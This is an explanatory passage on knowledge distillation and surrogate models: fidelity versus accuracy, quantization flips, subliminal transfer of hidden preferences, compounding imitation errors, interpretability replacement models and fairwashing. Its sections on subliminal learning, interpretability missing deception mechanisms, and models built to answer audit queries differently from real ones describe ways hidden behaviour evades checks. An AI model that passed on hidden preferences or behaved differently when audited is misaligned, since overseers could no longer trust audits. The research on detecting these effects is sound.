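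The engineer runs the teacher on every training ticket and records its logits, z_t. She then runs the student, softens both outputs with the same τ, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −τ² · Σ_j σ_j(z_t/τ) · log σ_j(z_s/τ),

averaged over the tickets, where z_s are the student's logits. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are identical. The factor τ² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. If she has correct labels, she can add a term that rewards the student for matching those too, which pulls it away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong.

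Softening the larger model's output probabilities too much obscures the information the small model is meant to learn from them. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports the best results at τ = 2, where τ is the temperature that controls the softening. At τ = 5, one small language model scored only 8.3% on mathematics problems.

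Many providers return only text. The engineer then trains the student to give a high probability to each token of the teacher's reply y to a prompt x:

L = −Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

This is ordinary fine-tuning on text that the teacher generated. The training data includes the reply the teacher produced, but not the other replies it might have produced.

### Why a student with enough capacity still differs

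A small student might fail to match its teacher because it is small. Stanton and colleagues (2021) ruled this out by giving the student the teacher's architecture, so that at least one setting of its weights would reproduce the teacher exactly. They also trained the student on the teacher's outputs alone, so that correct labels couldn't pull it away from the teacher, and measured fidelity separately from accuracy.

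A very small student network, trained on plenty of images of handwritten digits, agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. A larger student, ResNet-56, agreed with its teacher less than 80% of the time on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, even after synthetic images were added to its training set.

Those extra images raised the student's fidelity but lowered its test accuracy. With few images, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, and it lost this advantage as it copied the teacher more closely. When the teacher was an ensemble (the average of three networks), it was much more accurate than the student, and the student's fidelity and accuracy rose together.

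Fidelity may be low because many different students match the teacher on the training inputs but differ elsewhere, as described in the section on examples. If so, more or better data should help. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of varying the training images with a five-network teacher. The best reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for simple crops and flips at the same temperature. Using images that the teacher had not been trained on raised fidelity only slightly. Control students trained on a different teacher's outputs often agreed with this teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

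The other possible cause, which turned out to matter more, is that the student fails to match the teacher even on the training inputs. With the heaviest image variations, a student of the same architecture matched its teacher on only 60% of the images it was training on. A smaller network, ResNet-20, reached 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000.

To check whether training could produce a student that matched the teacher, the researchers started the student from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the trained student matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. An owner can't use this method to build a smaller model, because it requires access to the teacher's weights and a student with the same architecture.

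The ticket engineer can at least find out which problem she has by measuring agreement on her 2,000 construction examples. More tickets probably won't help if agreement is low on those examples, but they might if it is high on those examples and low on new tickets.

### Dataset size and language models

In Stanton and colleagues' main experiments, the student had at least as much data as the teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues gave the student less data than the teacher. For each amount of data, they trained one student on the teacher's outputs and an identical student on the correct labels. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100.

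| Student's data, as a share of the teacher's | Trained on correct labels | Trained on the teacher's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

They also found that the more distillation raised a student's agreement with the teacher, the more it tended to raise the student's accuracy. This limits the 2021 result to students that could have learned as much from the data itself, which gain little from copying a teacher closely. A company with 2,000 tickets and a large language model is much nearer the top of the table. The gains shrank when students received only the teacher's final labels instead of its probabilities, especially when data was scarce, so an engineer whose provider returns no probabilities loses much of the benefit.

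Ramesh and colleagues looked for the same link between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher in language models, using students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 sets of reasoning and instruction tasks. Distillation raised the average mathematics score of the smallest Qwen student by about 10% and that of the 7-billion-parameter one by 0.2%. But better students did not agree more with their teachers, which Ramesh and colleagues call a paradox. The correlation between a student's score and its agreement with the teacher was negative on all six mathematics sets, and statistically significant on two.

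Part of this may come from mixing students and teachers of different sizes. A strong student has to disagree with a weak teacher to beat it, but making a given student agree more with its teacher wouldn't necessarily make that student worse.

They also compared the students' written reasoning with the teacher's, by word overlap and by similarity of meaning. Neither measure predicted which students would do well. A student can reach the teacher's answer by different steps, and those steps will probably lead to a different answer on some other problems.

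### Whether the student keeps the teacher's uncertainty

A student trained on its teacher's text ought to vary its replies about as much as the teacher does, and two students trained the same way ought to behave alike. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested both using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the teacher and a smaller version of it as the student. They trained students on one sampled reply per biomedical question and found that the students' replies varied less than the teacher's. They attribute this to the students learning the single reply they saw for each question rather than the teacher's range of replies.

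The loss itself doesn't force this. Averaged over the replies the teacher might give, the one-reply loss is

E[−log p_S(y | x)] = −Σ_y p_T(y | x) · log p_S(y | x),

which is exactly the loss for matching the teacher's whole distribution. If 1,000 near-identical tickets each have a 90/10 split between labels A and B, about 900 will carry label A and 100 label B, and a student can learn the split from them. Narrowing is more likely when each prompt is unlike the others and the student memorizes its single reply. Cui and Pei's own results are mixed. In another experiment, with the training data and starting weights held fixed, the students varied slightly more than the teacher, a difference that they call negligible.

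The proposed remedy is to sample several replies per question. With five replies and a weighting by variance, the match between the teacher's variability and the student's (R²) rose from 0.07 to 0.15. This did no better than fine-tuning the student directly on the correct answers (also 0.15).

The variation between students matters more for an audit. Small random changes to the starting weights lowered a student's similarity to its teacher and made students differ more from one another. A retrained student is therefore a new surrogate, and the old validation figures don't apply to it, even if the training data is the same.

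### Whether low fidelity matters

If the company only wants correctly sorted tickets, it can ignore much of this, measure accuracy directly and keep whichever model scores higher.

The case is different when the company tested and approved the reference model itself. Suppose testers established that the model mishandles reports of stolen accounts on at most 0.1% of tickets, and management approved it for that reason. If the student disagrees with the model on a share d of tickets, the test result implies only that the student mishandles such reports on at most 0.1% + d of tickets. At 85% fidelity, d is 15%, so the limit is 15.1%. The student may well be safer than this, or even safer than the model, but only tests of the student can establish that.

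If the original tests are easy to repeat, the company can run them on the student, which mostly settles the dispute. It is harder to repeat a year of live service or several weeks of people trying to break the system. An accuracy score can't replace that evidence, because it covers only what the accuracy test measured. Stanton and colleagues make a related point about using distillation to transfer a large model's robustness or well-calibrated confidence. When their teacher was an ensemble, the student that matched it most closely was not always the most accurate, but its confidence scores were always the most reliable.

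### Answer changes hidden by equal accuracy

Owners can also make a model cheaper to run by compressing it, for instance by quantization. The compressed model needs no new training data and usually scores almost the same as the original, so owners can easily treat the two as the same model.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), by Dutta and colleagues, showed why that is unsafe. For most of the quantization methods, tasks and models they tested, accuracy stayed within 1%, yet many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These opposite changes cancel out in the accuracy score, as they do between any two equally accurate systems. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) calls any change in a model's top answer a decision flip.

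*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested image models converted to 8-bit numbers for use on phones and similar devices. The conversions that kept accuracy still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions. Conversion uses a small set of sample inputs to set the scale of the numbers, and two versions of the same model converted with different sets of 256 inputs disagreed with each other about as often. An owner who converts the same model a second time may change about as many decisions as the first conversion did.

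*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit quantization did the most damage on inputs where the uncompressed model was already unsure. In ticket sorting, these would be the borderline tickets, whose labels also vary most between runs of the uncompressed model.

### Behaviour outside the training prompts

A student can also pick up behaviour that its training prompts never call for. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed every reply that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than did a control student trained on numbers from an unmodified teacher.

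van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect on Qwen2.5-7B. It was weaker on Gemma and almost absent on Ministral. They also tried politicians. After learning from the numbers of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. Not every preference carried over, and students trained on the numbers of elephant-loving teachers named elephants less often.

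Inspecting the data would not have revealed the preference. In a test where the teacher preferred pandas, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, while random guessing would score 0.5.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that open a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its replies under the system prompt used in its training but in only 0.9% under another, so an auditor who tested it only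 with the second prompt would probably have missed the effect.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found the effect in a 160-million-parameter model with all its weights trained. They also found a far weaker effect between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and among those the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo and Qwen. The results are compatible, since Tang and colleagues searched many training settings for any sign of transfer, and a smaller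 search could easily miss an effect that weak.

The risk is therefore probably modest for most surrogates, because the student is usually a different model from the teacher. It is larger when a company fine-tunes a copy of the same model. It may also be larger when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as customer emails might. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), preferences can pass between different models with such prompts.

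A student that writes replies to customers has many chances to reveal a preference of this kind, while one that can only return one of five labels has few. High fidelity on tickets doesn't show how the student behaves on other inputs, so the engineer should also test it with prompts unlike any in its training data.

### Errors that accumulate over a sequence

If the program misfiles one ticket, the next ticket is unaffected, but a surrogate that holds a conversation or operates software changes its own later inputs. Suppose it fails to ask for an order number on its third turn. It then has to handle a conversation that the reference model would never have got into, and its training data contains nothing similar.

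Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let e be the surrogate's error rate per step, averaged over the situations that the reference meets when it is in control. The surrogate's expected total cost then exceeds the reference's by at most

T²·e.

For T = 50 and e = 0.01, the bound is 25, so up to half the run could be lost. If each error affected only its own step, the expected loss would be T·e = 0.5.

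The worst case is when all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 1% over 50 steps allows a rate of 50% on the first step and zero on the others. Half of all runs then go wrong immediately, and each of those loses all 50 steps. If the errors are spread evenly, 39% of runs contain at least one (1 − 0.99^50), and a surrogate that never recovers loses about 11 steps on average. A surrogate that usually recovers loses far fewer steps.

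The remedy is to train the surrogate on the situations it reaches when it runs. In DAgger, which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the engineer runs the surrogate and records those situations. She then runs the reference on each one, adds its outputs to the training data, retrains the surrogate, and repeats the process. The bound becomes roughly u·T·e, where e is now the error rate on the situations the surrogate reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total loss if the reference takes over afterwards. With u = 2, the same numbers give a bound of about 1. The engineer has to do this while she can still call the reference model.

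Writing text is also a sequence of steps, since each token depends on the ones before it. A student trained only on its teacher's replies has never had to continue from its own mistakes. Ramesh and colleagues tested generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which addresses this problem. For part of the training, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, which the student learns to match. The method needs those probabilities, so it doesn't work with a provider that returns only text. It doesn't prevent subliminal learning either. Tang and colleagues saw preferences pass to the student in fewer training steps with this kind of training than with training on the teacher's text.

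Dylan Foster and colleagues argued in 2024, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic about plain imitation. Suppose the reference always acts the same way in the same situation. Any run in which the surrogate never departs from the reference then has the same outcome as the reference's run, so the expected loss is at most

R · Pr[at least one departure in the run],

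where R is the most that a single run can win or lose. With R = T and a departure probability of T·e, this is T²·e again.

They add an account of how the departure probability falls with training. If the student uses the same weights at every step and trains on n complete runs with the log loss shown earlier, that probability is of the order ln|Π|/n, where Π is the set of behaviours the student could learn. The expression doesn't contain T, because longer runs provide more examples and so lower the error rate per step. If a fixed amount depends on each run, as when a run settles one insurance claim, the expected loss doesn't have to grow with the run's length. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the student, querying the reference on situations the surrogate itself reaches can't improve on this guarantee.

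The argument depends on Π containing the reference's behaviour and on training finding it. A much smaller student may not be able to represent that behaviour, and in experiments by Stanton and colleagues, training failed to find a match even when one existed. If an engineer has measured e at 1% and can't get it any lower, the older bound still applies.

The analysis suggests that it is better to count complete runs than individual steps. If a surrogate agrees with the reference on 300 independent steps, we can be 95% confident that its error rate per step is below 1%, but up to half of all 50-step runs could still contain an error. If it agrees on every step of 300 complete reference runs, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs contain an error.

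### Agent workflows compiled into a small model

Companies now have a reason to build surrogates that carry out a sequence of actions. Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, trained small models to carry out entire customer-service procedures. They drew each procedure as a flowchart, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write thousands of conversations along valid paths through it, and fine-tuned a model of 3 or 8 billion parameters on them. The small model then ran without the flowchart. They compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 given the whole flowchart in its prompt, and with an orchestrator, a program that calls Claude separately for each step.

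The small models cost 128 to 462 times less per conversation than Claude with the flowchart. On travel booking, for example, a conversation cost $0.001 instead of $0.133. A conversation counted as a failure if the judge, again Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave it 3 or less out of 5 for task completion.

| Procedure | Small model | Failures, small model | Failures, orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 3 billion | 5.5% | 24.0% |
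| Zoom support | 8 billion | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims | 8 billion | 9.0% | 17.0% |

Dennis and colleagues say that the 8-billion-parameter models reached 87% to 98% of the quality of Claude with the flowchart. These are ratios of scores on a scale that starts at 1, so even the worst possible conversation would count as at least 20%. If 1 is subtracted from each score so that the scale starts at zero, the lowest figure falls from 87% to 83%.

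These numbers don't measure fidelity, because the judge rated whole conversations and didn't check whether the small model took the branch that Claude would have taken. Claude also wrote the training conversations and played the customers. A second judge, GPT-4.1, gave similar results, but either judge can miss factual errors. In one published example, the small model advised a customer to visit Kyoto's Gion Festival in late May or early June, but the festival is in July. The judge gave the conversation 5 out of 5 for completing the task.

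The small model is trained by plain imitation, on conversations whose earlier turns are Claude's and follow a valid path. Its insurance conversations averaged about 20 turns, roughly half of them its own. If one bad turn ruins a conversation and all turns are equally risky, a 9% failure rate per conversation means the model errs on about 0.9% of its turns. It would then score 99% on a check of single turns despite failing in 9% of conversations.

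Dennis and colleagues also say that their design rules out routing errors, in which the orchestrator picks the wrong next step. The small model has no separate router to fail, but it can still take the wrong branch, and no log will record the mistake.

When a procedure changes, the company has to retrain the model. Dennis and colleagues estimate that this takes 30 to 50 minutes on a large machine, including a check on 50 simulated customers. Even if all 50 conversations succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 5.8%. The insurance flowchart has 2,381 paths, so the check covers at most about 2% of them.

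A more informative audit would compare the small model with Claude at the six decision points in the insurance procedure's flowchart. The company could replay recorded conversations up to each point, ask both models for the next turn, and count how often they take different branches. It should then repeat the comparison on conversations the small model conducted itself, because those contain situations that Claude's conversations never reach.

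## Simplified models used to explain the original

A company may keep the language model in service and build a surrogate only to understand it. The support manager, for example, could fit a small decision tree to the model's labels and read the tree to learn how the model sorts tickets. Her reasoning would run as follows:

1. The tree gives the same label as the model on a sample of tickets.
2. The tree works by a rule, R.
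3. Therefore the model works by R.
4. Therefore the model will follow R on new tickets.

The manager can check the first two statements directly. But matching labels are not enough to show that the model works by R, because many different rules give the same labels on any sample. Suppose the tree's first split is on whether the ticket came through the billing form. Nearly everyone who used that form in the past wrote about billing, so the tree agrees with the model on 97% of old tickets. But the model may use only the text of the message, not the form. In that case, if the company merges its forms into one, the manager will wrongly expect the model to stop recognising billing tickets.

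Agreement on a random sample lets her use R to predict most of the model's labels on tickets from the same distribution, D. But she wanted an explanation mainly to predict what the model will do with other kinds of ticket. For that, she needs tests on those tickets or evidence about what happens inside the model.

### Readable copies of neural networks

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published Trepan, an early method of this kind, in 1996. It extracts a decision tree from a trained neural network, and they judged the tree by its fidelity to the network.

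Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, propose that a readable copy could also replace the original where explanations matter more than accuracy. They studied DR-CAML, a neural network that reads hospital discharge summaries and assigns diagnosis and procedure codes. They trained 8,922 linear models, one per code, to predict DR-CAML's output from the words in a summary. Under their proposal, a hospital could use these linear models instead of DR-CAML, and anyone could see which words raise or lower the score for a code.

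How well the linear models could replace DR-CAML depends on the measure. For a given code, the AUC is the probability that a summary with the code gets a higher score than a summary without it. Averaged over the true codes, it was 0.901 for the linear models and 0.906 for DR-CAML. But of the eight highest-scoring codes for a summary, 48% were correct for the linear models and 70% for DR-CAML. Linear models trained directly on the true codes reached 55%. Picking the top eight codes requires comparing scores across 8,922 separate linear models, whereas the AUC only compares scores for the same code. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because the separate models don't score on a common scale.

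A hospital that replaced DR-CAML with the linear models would get more wrong codes, but the explanations would be true of the system in use. If the hospital kept DR-CAML and used the linear models only to explain it, staff would first have to check that both models gave the same prediction in the case being explained. Even then, the word weights might not show how DR-CAML reached it.

### Simplifying a network that matches brackets

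Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of balanced brackets such as "([]){}". The strings used 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. The network had to predict each closing bracket, which must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

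One test set reused the patterns of opening and closing brackets from the 200,000 training strings but changed the bracket types, so that "(){}" might become "[]()". Another contained new patterns, and a third contained strings with deeper nesting. The original network was perfect on the familiar patterns, nearly perfect on the new ones and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings.

The network has two layers. The first appears to work out how deeply each position is nested, and the second uses that depth to find the matching bracket. It does so by attention: every position i has a query vector q_i and every position j a key vector k_j, and the weight that i gives to j is

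exp(q_i·k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l).

Friedman and colleagues simplified this second layer in three ways that researchers commonly use to study networks. With singular value decomposition (SVD), they kept only the directions along which the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings were largest. With clustering, they replaced each key and query with the nearest of a few typical ones. With one-hot attention, they gave all the weight to the position with the highest score. They then compared each simplified network's predictions with the original's.

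| Simplification | Fitted to sample strings? | Familiar patterns | New patterns | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | yes | almost 100% agreement with 4 of 32 dimensions | much less agreement | less agreement |
| Clustering | yes | close agreement | less agreement | less agreement |
| One-hot attention | no | close agreement | close agreement | less agreement, slightly more accurate than the original |

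Someone who looked only at familiar patterns would conclude that four dimensions explain how the network matches brackets, and would wrongly predict that it fails on new patterns, where it is almost perfect. Someone who relied on one-hot attention would slightly overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting. On deep strings, the network often gives the most weight to the correct bracket but too much to others, and one-hot attention removes that extra weight.

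The familiar set contains no strings longer than 30 brackets, because long patterns almost never repeat. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new patterns, and the results were almost the same as on the long strings with new patterns. An auditor who validated the simplified network on a random sample from D would therefore have seen the disagreement on new patterns, but not the failures on deeper strings, since D contains no strings that deep.

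### Why a simplification drops what new inputs need

SVD chooses its directions from the sample. If the sample vectors form the rows of a matrix with singular values s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ …, keeping the first k directions gives the smallest possible total squared error for k dimensions, which is

s_(k+1)² + s_(k+2)² + …

SVD minimizes the total squared error only over the sample. Suppose one feature is +1 or −1 on every vector, and another, in an unrelated direction, is 3 on one vector in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. Their average squares are 1 and 0.009, so SVD keeps the common feature and drops the rare one, which adds very little error. If half of the new inputs have the rare feature, its average square rises to 4.5, and the simplified model is missing the largest component of the new data. Dropping a feature that never appears in the sample adds no error to the total.

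Something like this seems to have happened with the brackets. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of positions between them, and whether a depth is odd or even is one of the strongest features in the keys and queries. The simplified networks kept that feature but lost some finer information about depth, so they often picked a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. In one comparison, an eight-dimensional version did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the original handled well. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may represent deeper levels in extra directions, which an SVD fitted to shallower strings discards.

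Fitting the simplified model to a wider range of inputs should help, but only if the researcher knows in advance which inputs to include. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they studied the retina with simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so no experiment with those patterns could have shown what the cells do. A wider range of inputs also wouldn't fix every case, because a network can represent a feature weakly and still rely on it to decide the answer. How strongly it represents a feature depends partly on how common the feature is in training and how hard it is to compute.

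### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on somewhat larger networks that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the networks on Java functions, then tested them on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each network had 16 attention heads, each of which computes one pattern of attention, and the researchers simplified one head at a time.

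The simplified networks agreed with the original less often on the other languages than on Java. Agreement did not visibly drop on deeply nested Java, perhaps because surrounding code also helps predict brackets that people write. The drop was small for spaces and keywords and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function.

Most of the trouble with repeated names came from a single attention head. When the researchers reduced it to 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. The head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. To copy a name, a program has to find exactly the right place, so small errors in its keys and queries matter more than they do for predicting a space.

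These networks are tiny by current standards, and simplifying one component at a time is a mild change. Explanations of large models usually simplify many components at once, which could make the disagreement larger.

### Replacement models for large language models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic build an interpretable stand-in for a language model. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The researchers train a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the MLPs' outputs using millions of "features", with only about a hundred active at any position. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Copenhagen or the first letter of a word.

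A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs. For an 18-layer language model, the largest version had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, 50% agreement would have been too low to put the engineer's ticket program into use.

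To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a more exact version, the local replacement model. They hold the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt, and add the transcoder's error back in. If y is an MLP's output on the prompt and ŷ is the transcoder's, they add

e = y − ŷ,

so that ŷ + e = y. The local model's output now matches the original's exactly. This match is no evidence that the explanation is right, because it holds for any transcoder. One that always returned zero would match too, since e would then be the whole of y.

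Auditors need to know how much of the answer passes through the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of the influences among the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output. Their replacement score is the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt entirely through features. Their completeness score also includes partial credit for partly explained paths. On one example prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. A simpler design with a separate transcoder for each layer had nearly the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

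An error term has effects but no traceable causes, so an explanation that reaches one stops there. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder is least reliable on prompts like this one, which are unlike most of the text it learned from, and safety researchers care a great deal about such prompts.

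The graphs also leave out how the model computed its attention weights. Given a question with three options for the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly answered "B". The graph shows that a feature marking the correct option led to this answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

### Testing the mechanism as well as the answer

A stronger test is to make the same change inside both models and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues altered features in the local replacement model and made the corresponding changes in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew with each further layer. They also switched off individual features in the original and measured the effect on other features. The graph's estimates of these influences had a rank correlation of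 0.72 with the measured effects. They treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses that each need a separate experiment.

The transcoder can also misrepresent the original's steps. In the version with one transcoder per layer, the answer to a question about capitals built up along a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The main design, which lets a feature write to all later layers, collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. Training favours this because it penalises active features, and one feature usually incurs a smaller penalty than seven. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the original works in several steps.

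Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the general difficulty the "proxy fidelity problem". They are mainly concerned with negative findings. If a company searches a replacement model for signs of deception and finds none, the original could still contain a mechanism for deception that the replacement lacks, because the two can produce the same outputs in different ways. They recommend stating exactly what the search covered, for instance by saying that it found no such mechanism among the 10% of components with the highest influence scores.

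They consider interchange interventions a promising test. For the bracket network, a researcher would run the original on two strings, copy the internal value that supposedly represents depth from one run into the other, and see which bracket the network closes. If the explanation is right, the network should close the bracket at the copied depth. This tests the mechanism directly, but only on the strings the researcher tries. Knowledge of the mechanism can also help prove a claim about every input in a region, which a later section covers.

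Even careful experiments can fail to settle which explanation of a model is correct. Barez and colleagues describe successive attempts to explain small networks trained on group operations, a generalised form of arithmetic. One team explained the networks' algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete in 2025 and gave a broader account.

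These simplified models don't reduce the compute needed to run the original. Training a transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, according to Barez and colleagues. The local replacement model also needs a full run of the original on each prompt to supply the attention weights and error terms, so it cannot replace the original.

### Small models that explain large ones

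A cheaper model can sometimes be used to explain the original model's answers. LIME, a popular method, explains a single answer by removing different sets of words from the input and recording the model's answer to each variant. It then fits a linear model to those answers, which gives each word a weight. Explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers with 1,000 variants each takes 50,000 calls and costs more than $100.

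Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, had a small model answer the variants instead. Since the two models may behave differently, they screen in two stages. For each task, they take up to 50 inputs and explain each one twice, once with the small model and once with the large one. They then check how well each explanation predicts the large model's answers on the variants. The small model passes if

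average(q_small − 0.9·q_large) > 0

with 99% confidence, where q is the share of variants that an explanation predicts correctly. After that, they use the small model's explanation only for inputs on which both models give the same answer, and pay for the large model's explanation on the rest.

Small models reportedly explained the large model with over 90% fidelity and at 88% lower cost. Fidelity is measured relative to the large model's own explanations, so if those predict 85% of its answers on the variants, a small model could reach 90% fidelity by predicting about 77%. The savings depend on the task. With a small model running locally, the cost of explaining GPT-4o fell by a factor of 14 on sentences from film reviews but only by a factor of about 6 on exam questions, presumably because the models disagreed more often there.

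This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Chlenski and colleagues that models with the same answer often rely on different parts of the input, because the screening doesn't compare the word weights themselves. Two explanations with different weights can make similar predictions, especially if removing a few words rarely changes the answer. In that case, an explanation that always predicts the original answer would also score well, so a user should compare scores against that baseline.

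The explanations were still useful in practice. Liu and colleagues planted harmful examples in GPT-4o's prompt until its accuracy at judging film reviews fell below 80%, then removed the examples that an explanation marked as harmful. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with the small model's explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% when they removed examples at random. This task only requires an explanation to find the right examples to delete, so a claim about why GPT-4o gave a particular answer would need stronger evidence.

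### Surrogates chosen to look fair

The examples so far assume an honest search for the best explanation. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) considered a company that wants to hide discrimination. Many simple models match the original about equally well, so the company can pick one that treats groups more equally than the original does and present it as the explanation, a practice they call fairwashing.

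Unfairness was measured as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If the surrogate disagrees with the original on a share d_1 of one group and d_0 of the other, its difference can be smaller than the original's by up to d_1 + d_0. The table shows how little fidelity a surrogate can lose while shrinking the difference, using a lender's model that approves 40% of men and 30% of women.

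| Surrogate | Women's share of applicants | Men approved | Women approved | Fidelity, men | Fidelity, women | Fidelity overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects some more men, approves some more women | 50% | 35% | 35% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Approves some more women | 10% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 90% | 99% |

The lender's model favours men by ten percentage points, but both surrogates look perfectly fair. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the less the treatment of that group affects overall fidelity.

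To find such surrogates automatically, Aïvodji and colleagues wrote LaundryML. It searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β)·(disagreement with the original) + β·(unfairness) + λ·(number of rules),

where a larger β puts more weight on looking fair. From the many lists it produced, they took the one with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the original. On US census data, where the task was to predict who earns over $50,000, unfairness fell from 0.13 to 0.058 at a fidelity of 91%. On criminal records from Florida, it fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 75%.

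Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate, because each one only has to match the original model on one person. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women in the census data who had received the unfavourable prediction from the model. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the same prediction and showed no unfairness among similar people.

### Whether an auditor can detect it

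In the 2019 experiments, LaundryML fitted its rules to the people who had complained, and fidelity was slightly lower on other people. This suggested that an auditor could detect a company's manipulation by looking for such a drop. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this on four datasets in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* and found that fidelity was about the same on new people. The surrogates also matched other models trained for the same task about as well as the one they were built to explain, so they would probably still match the original after an update. The researchers concluded that changes in fidelity alone are not a workable way to detect manipulation.

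Another proposed measure is the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. If surrogates that match the original equally well have unfairness anywhere from 0.02 to 0.20, a company that presents one at 0.02 has proved very little about the original's fairness. The range measures how much room a company has to manipulate the result through its choice of surrogate, but it can't establish that a particular company did so.

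Another check compares fidelity between groups. In the table above, it would expose the surrogate that matches all the men and only 90% of the women, but not the one that matches 95% of both. To catch the second one, the auditor would also have to look at the direction of the disagreements, which always favour women and never favour men. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some difference between groups is inevitable with any imperfect surrogate, and that auditors cannot rule out fairwashing completely.

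An auditor who can obtain the original's decisions can calculate the approval rates for men and women directly, so a surrogate that hides the difference won't affect her result. To mislead her, a dishonest company has to falsify the decisions themselves, for example by answering her queries differently from its customers'. Dylan Slack and others showed in 2020 that discrimination can be hidden from LIME in a similar way, by building a model that responds differently to the artificial inputs LIME sends.

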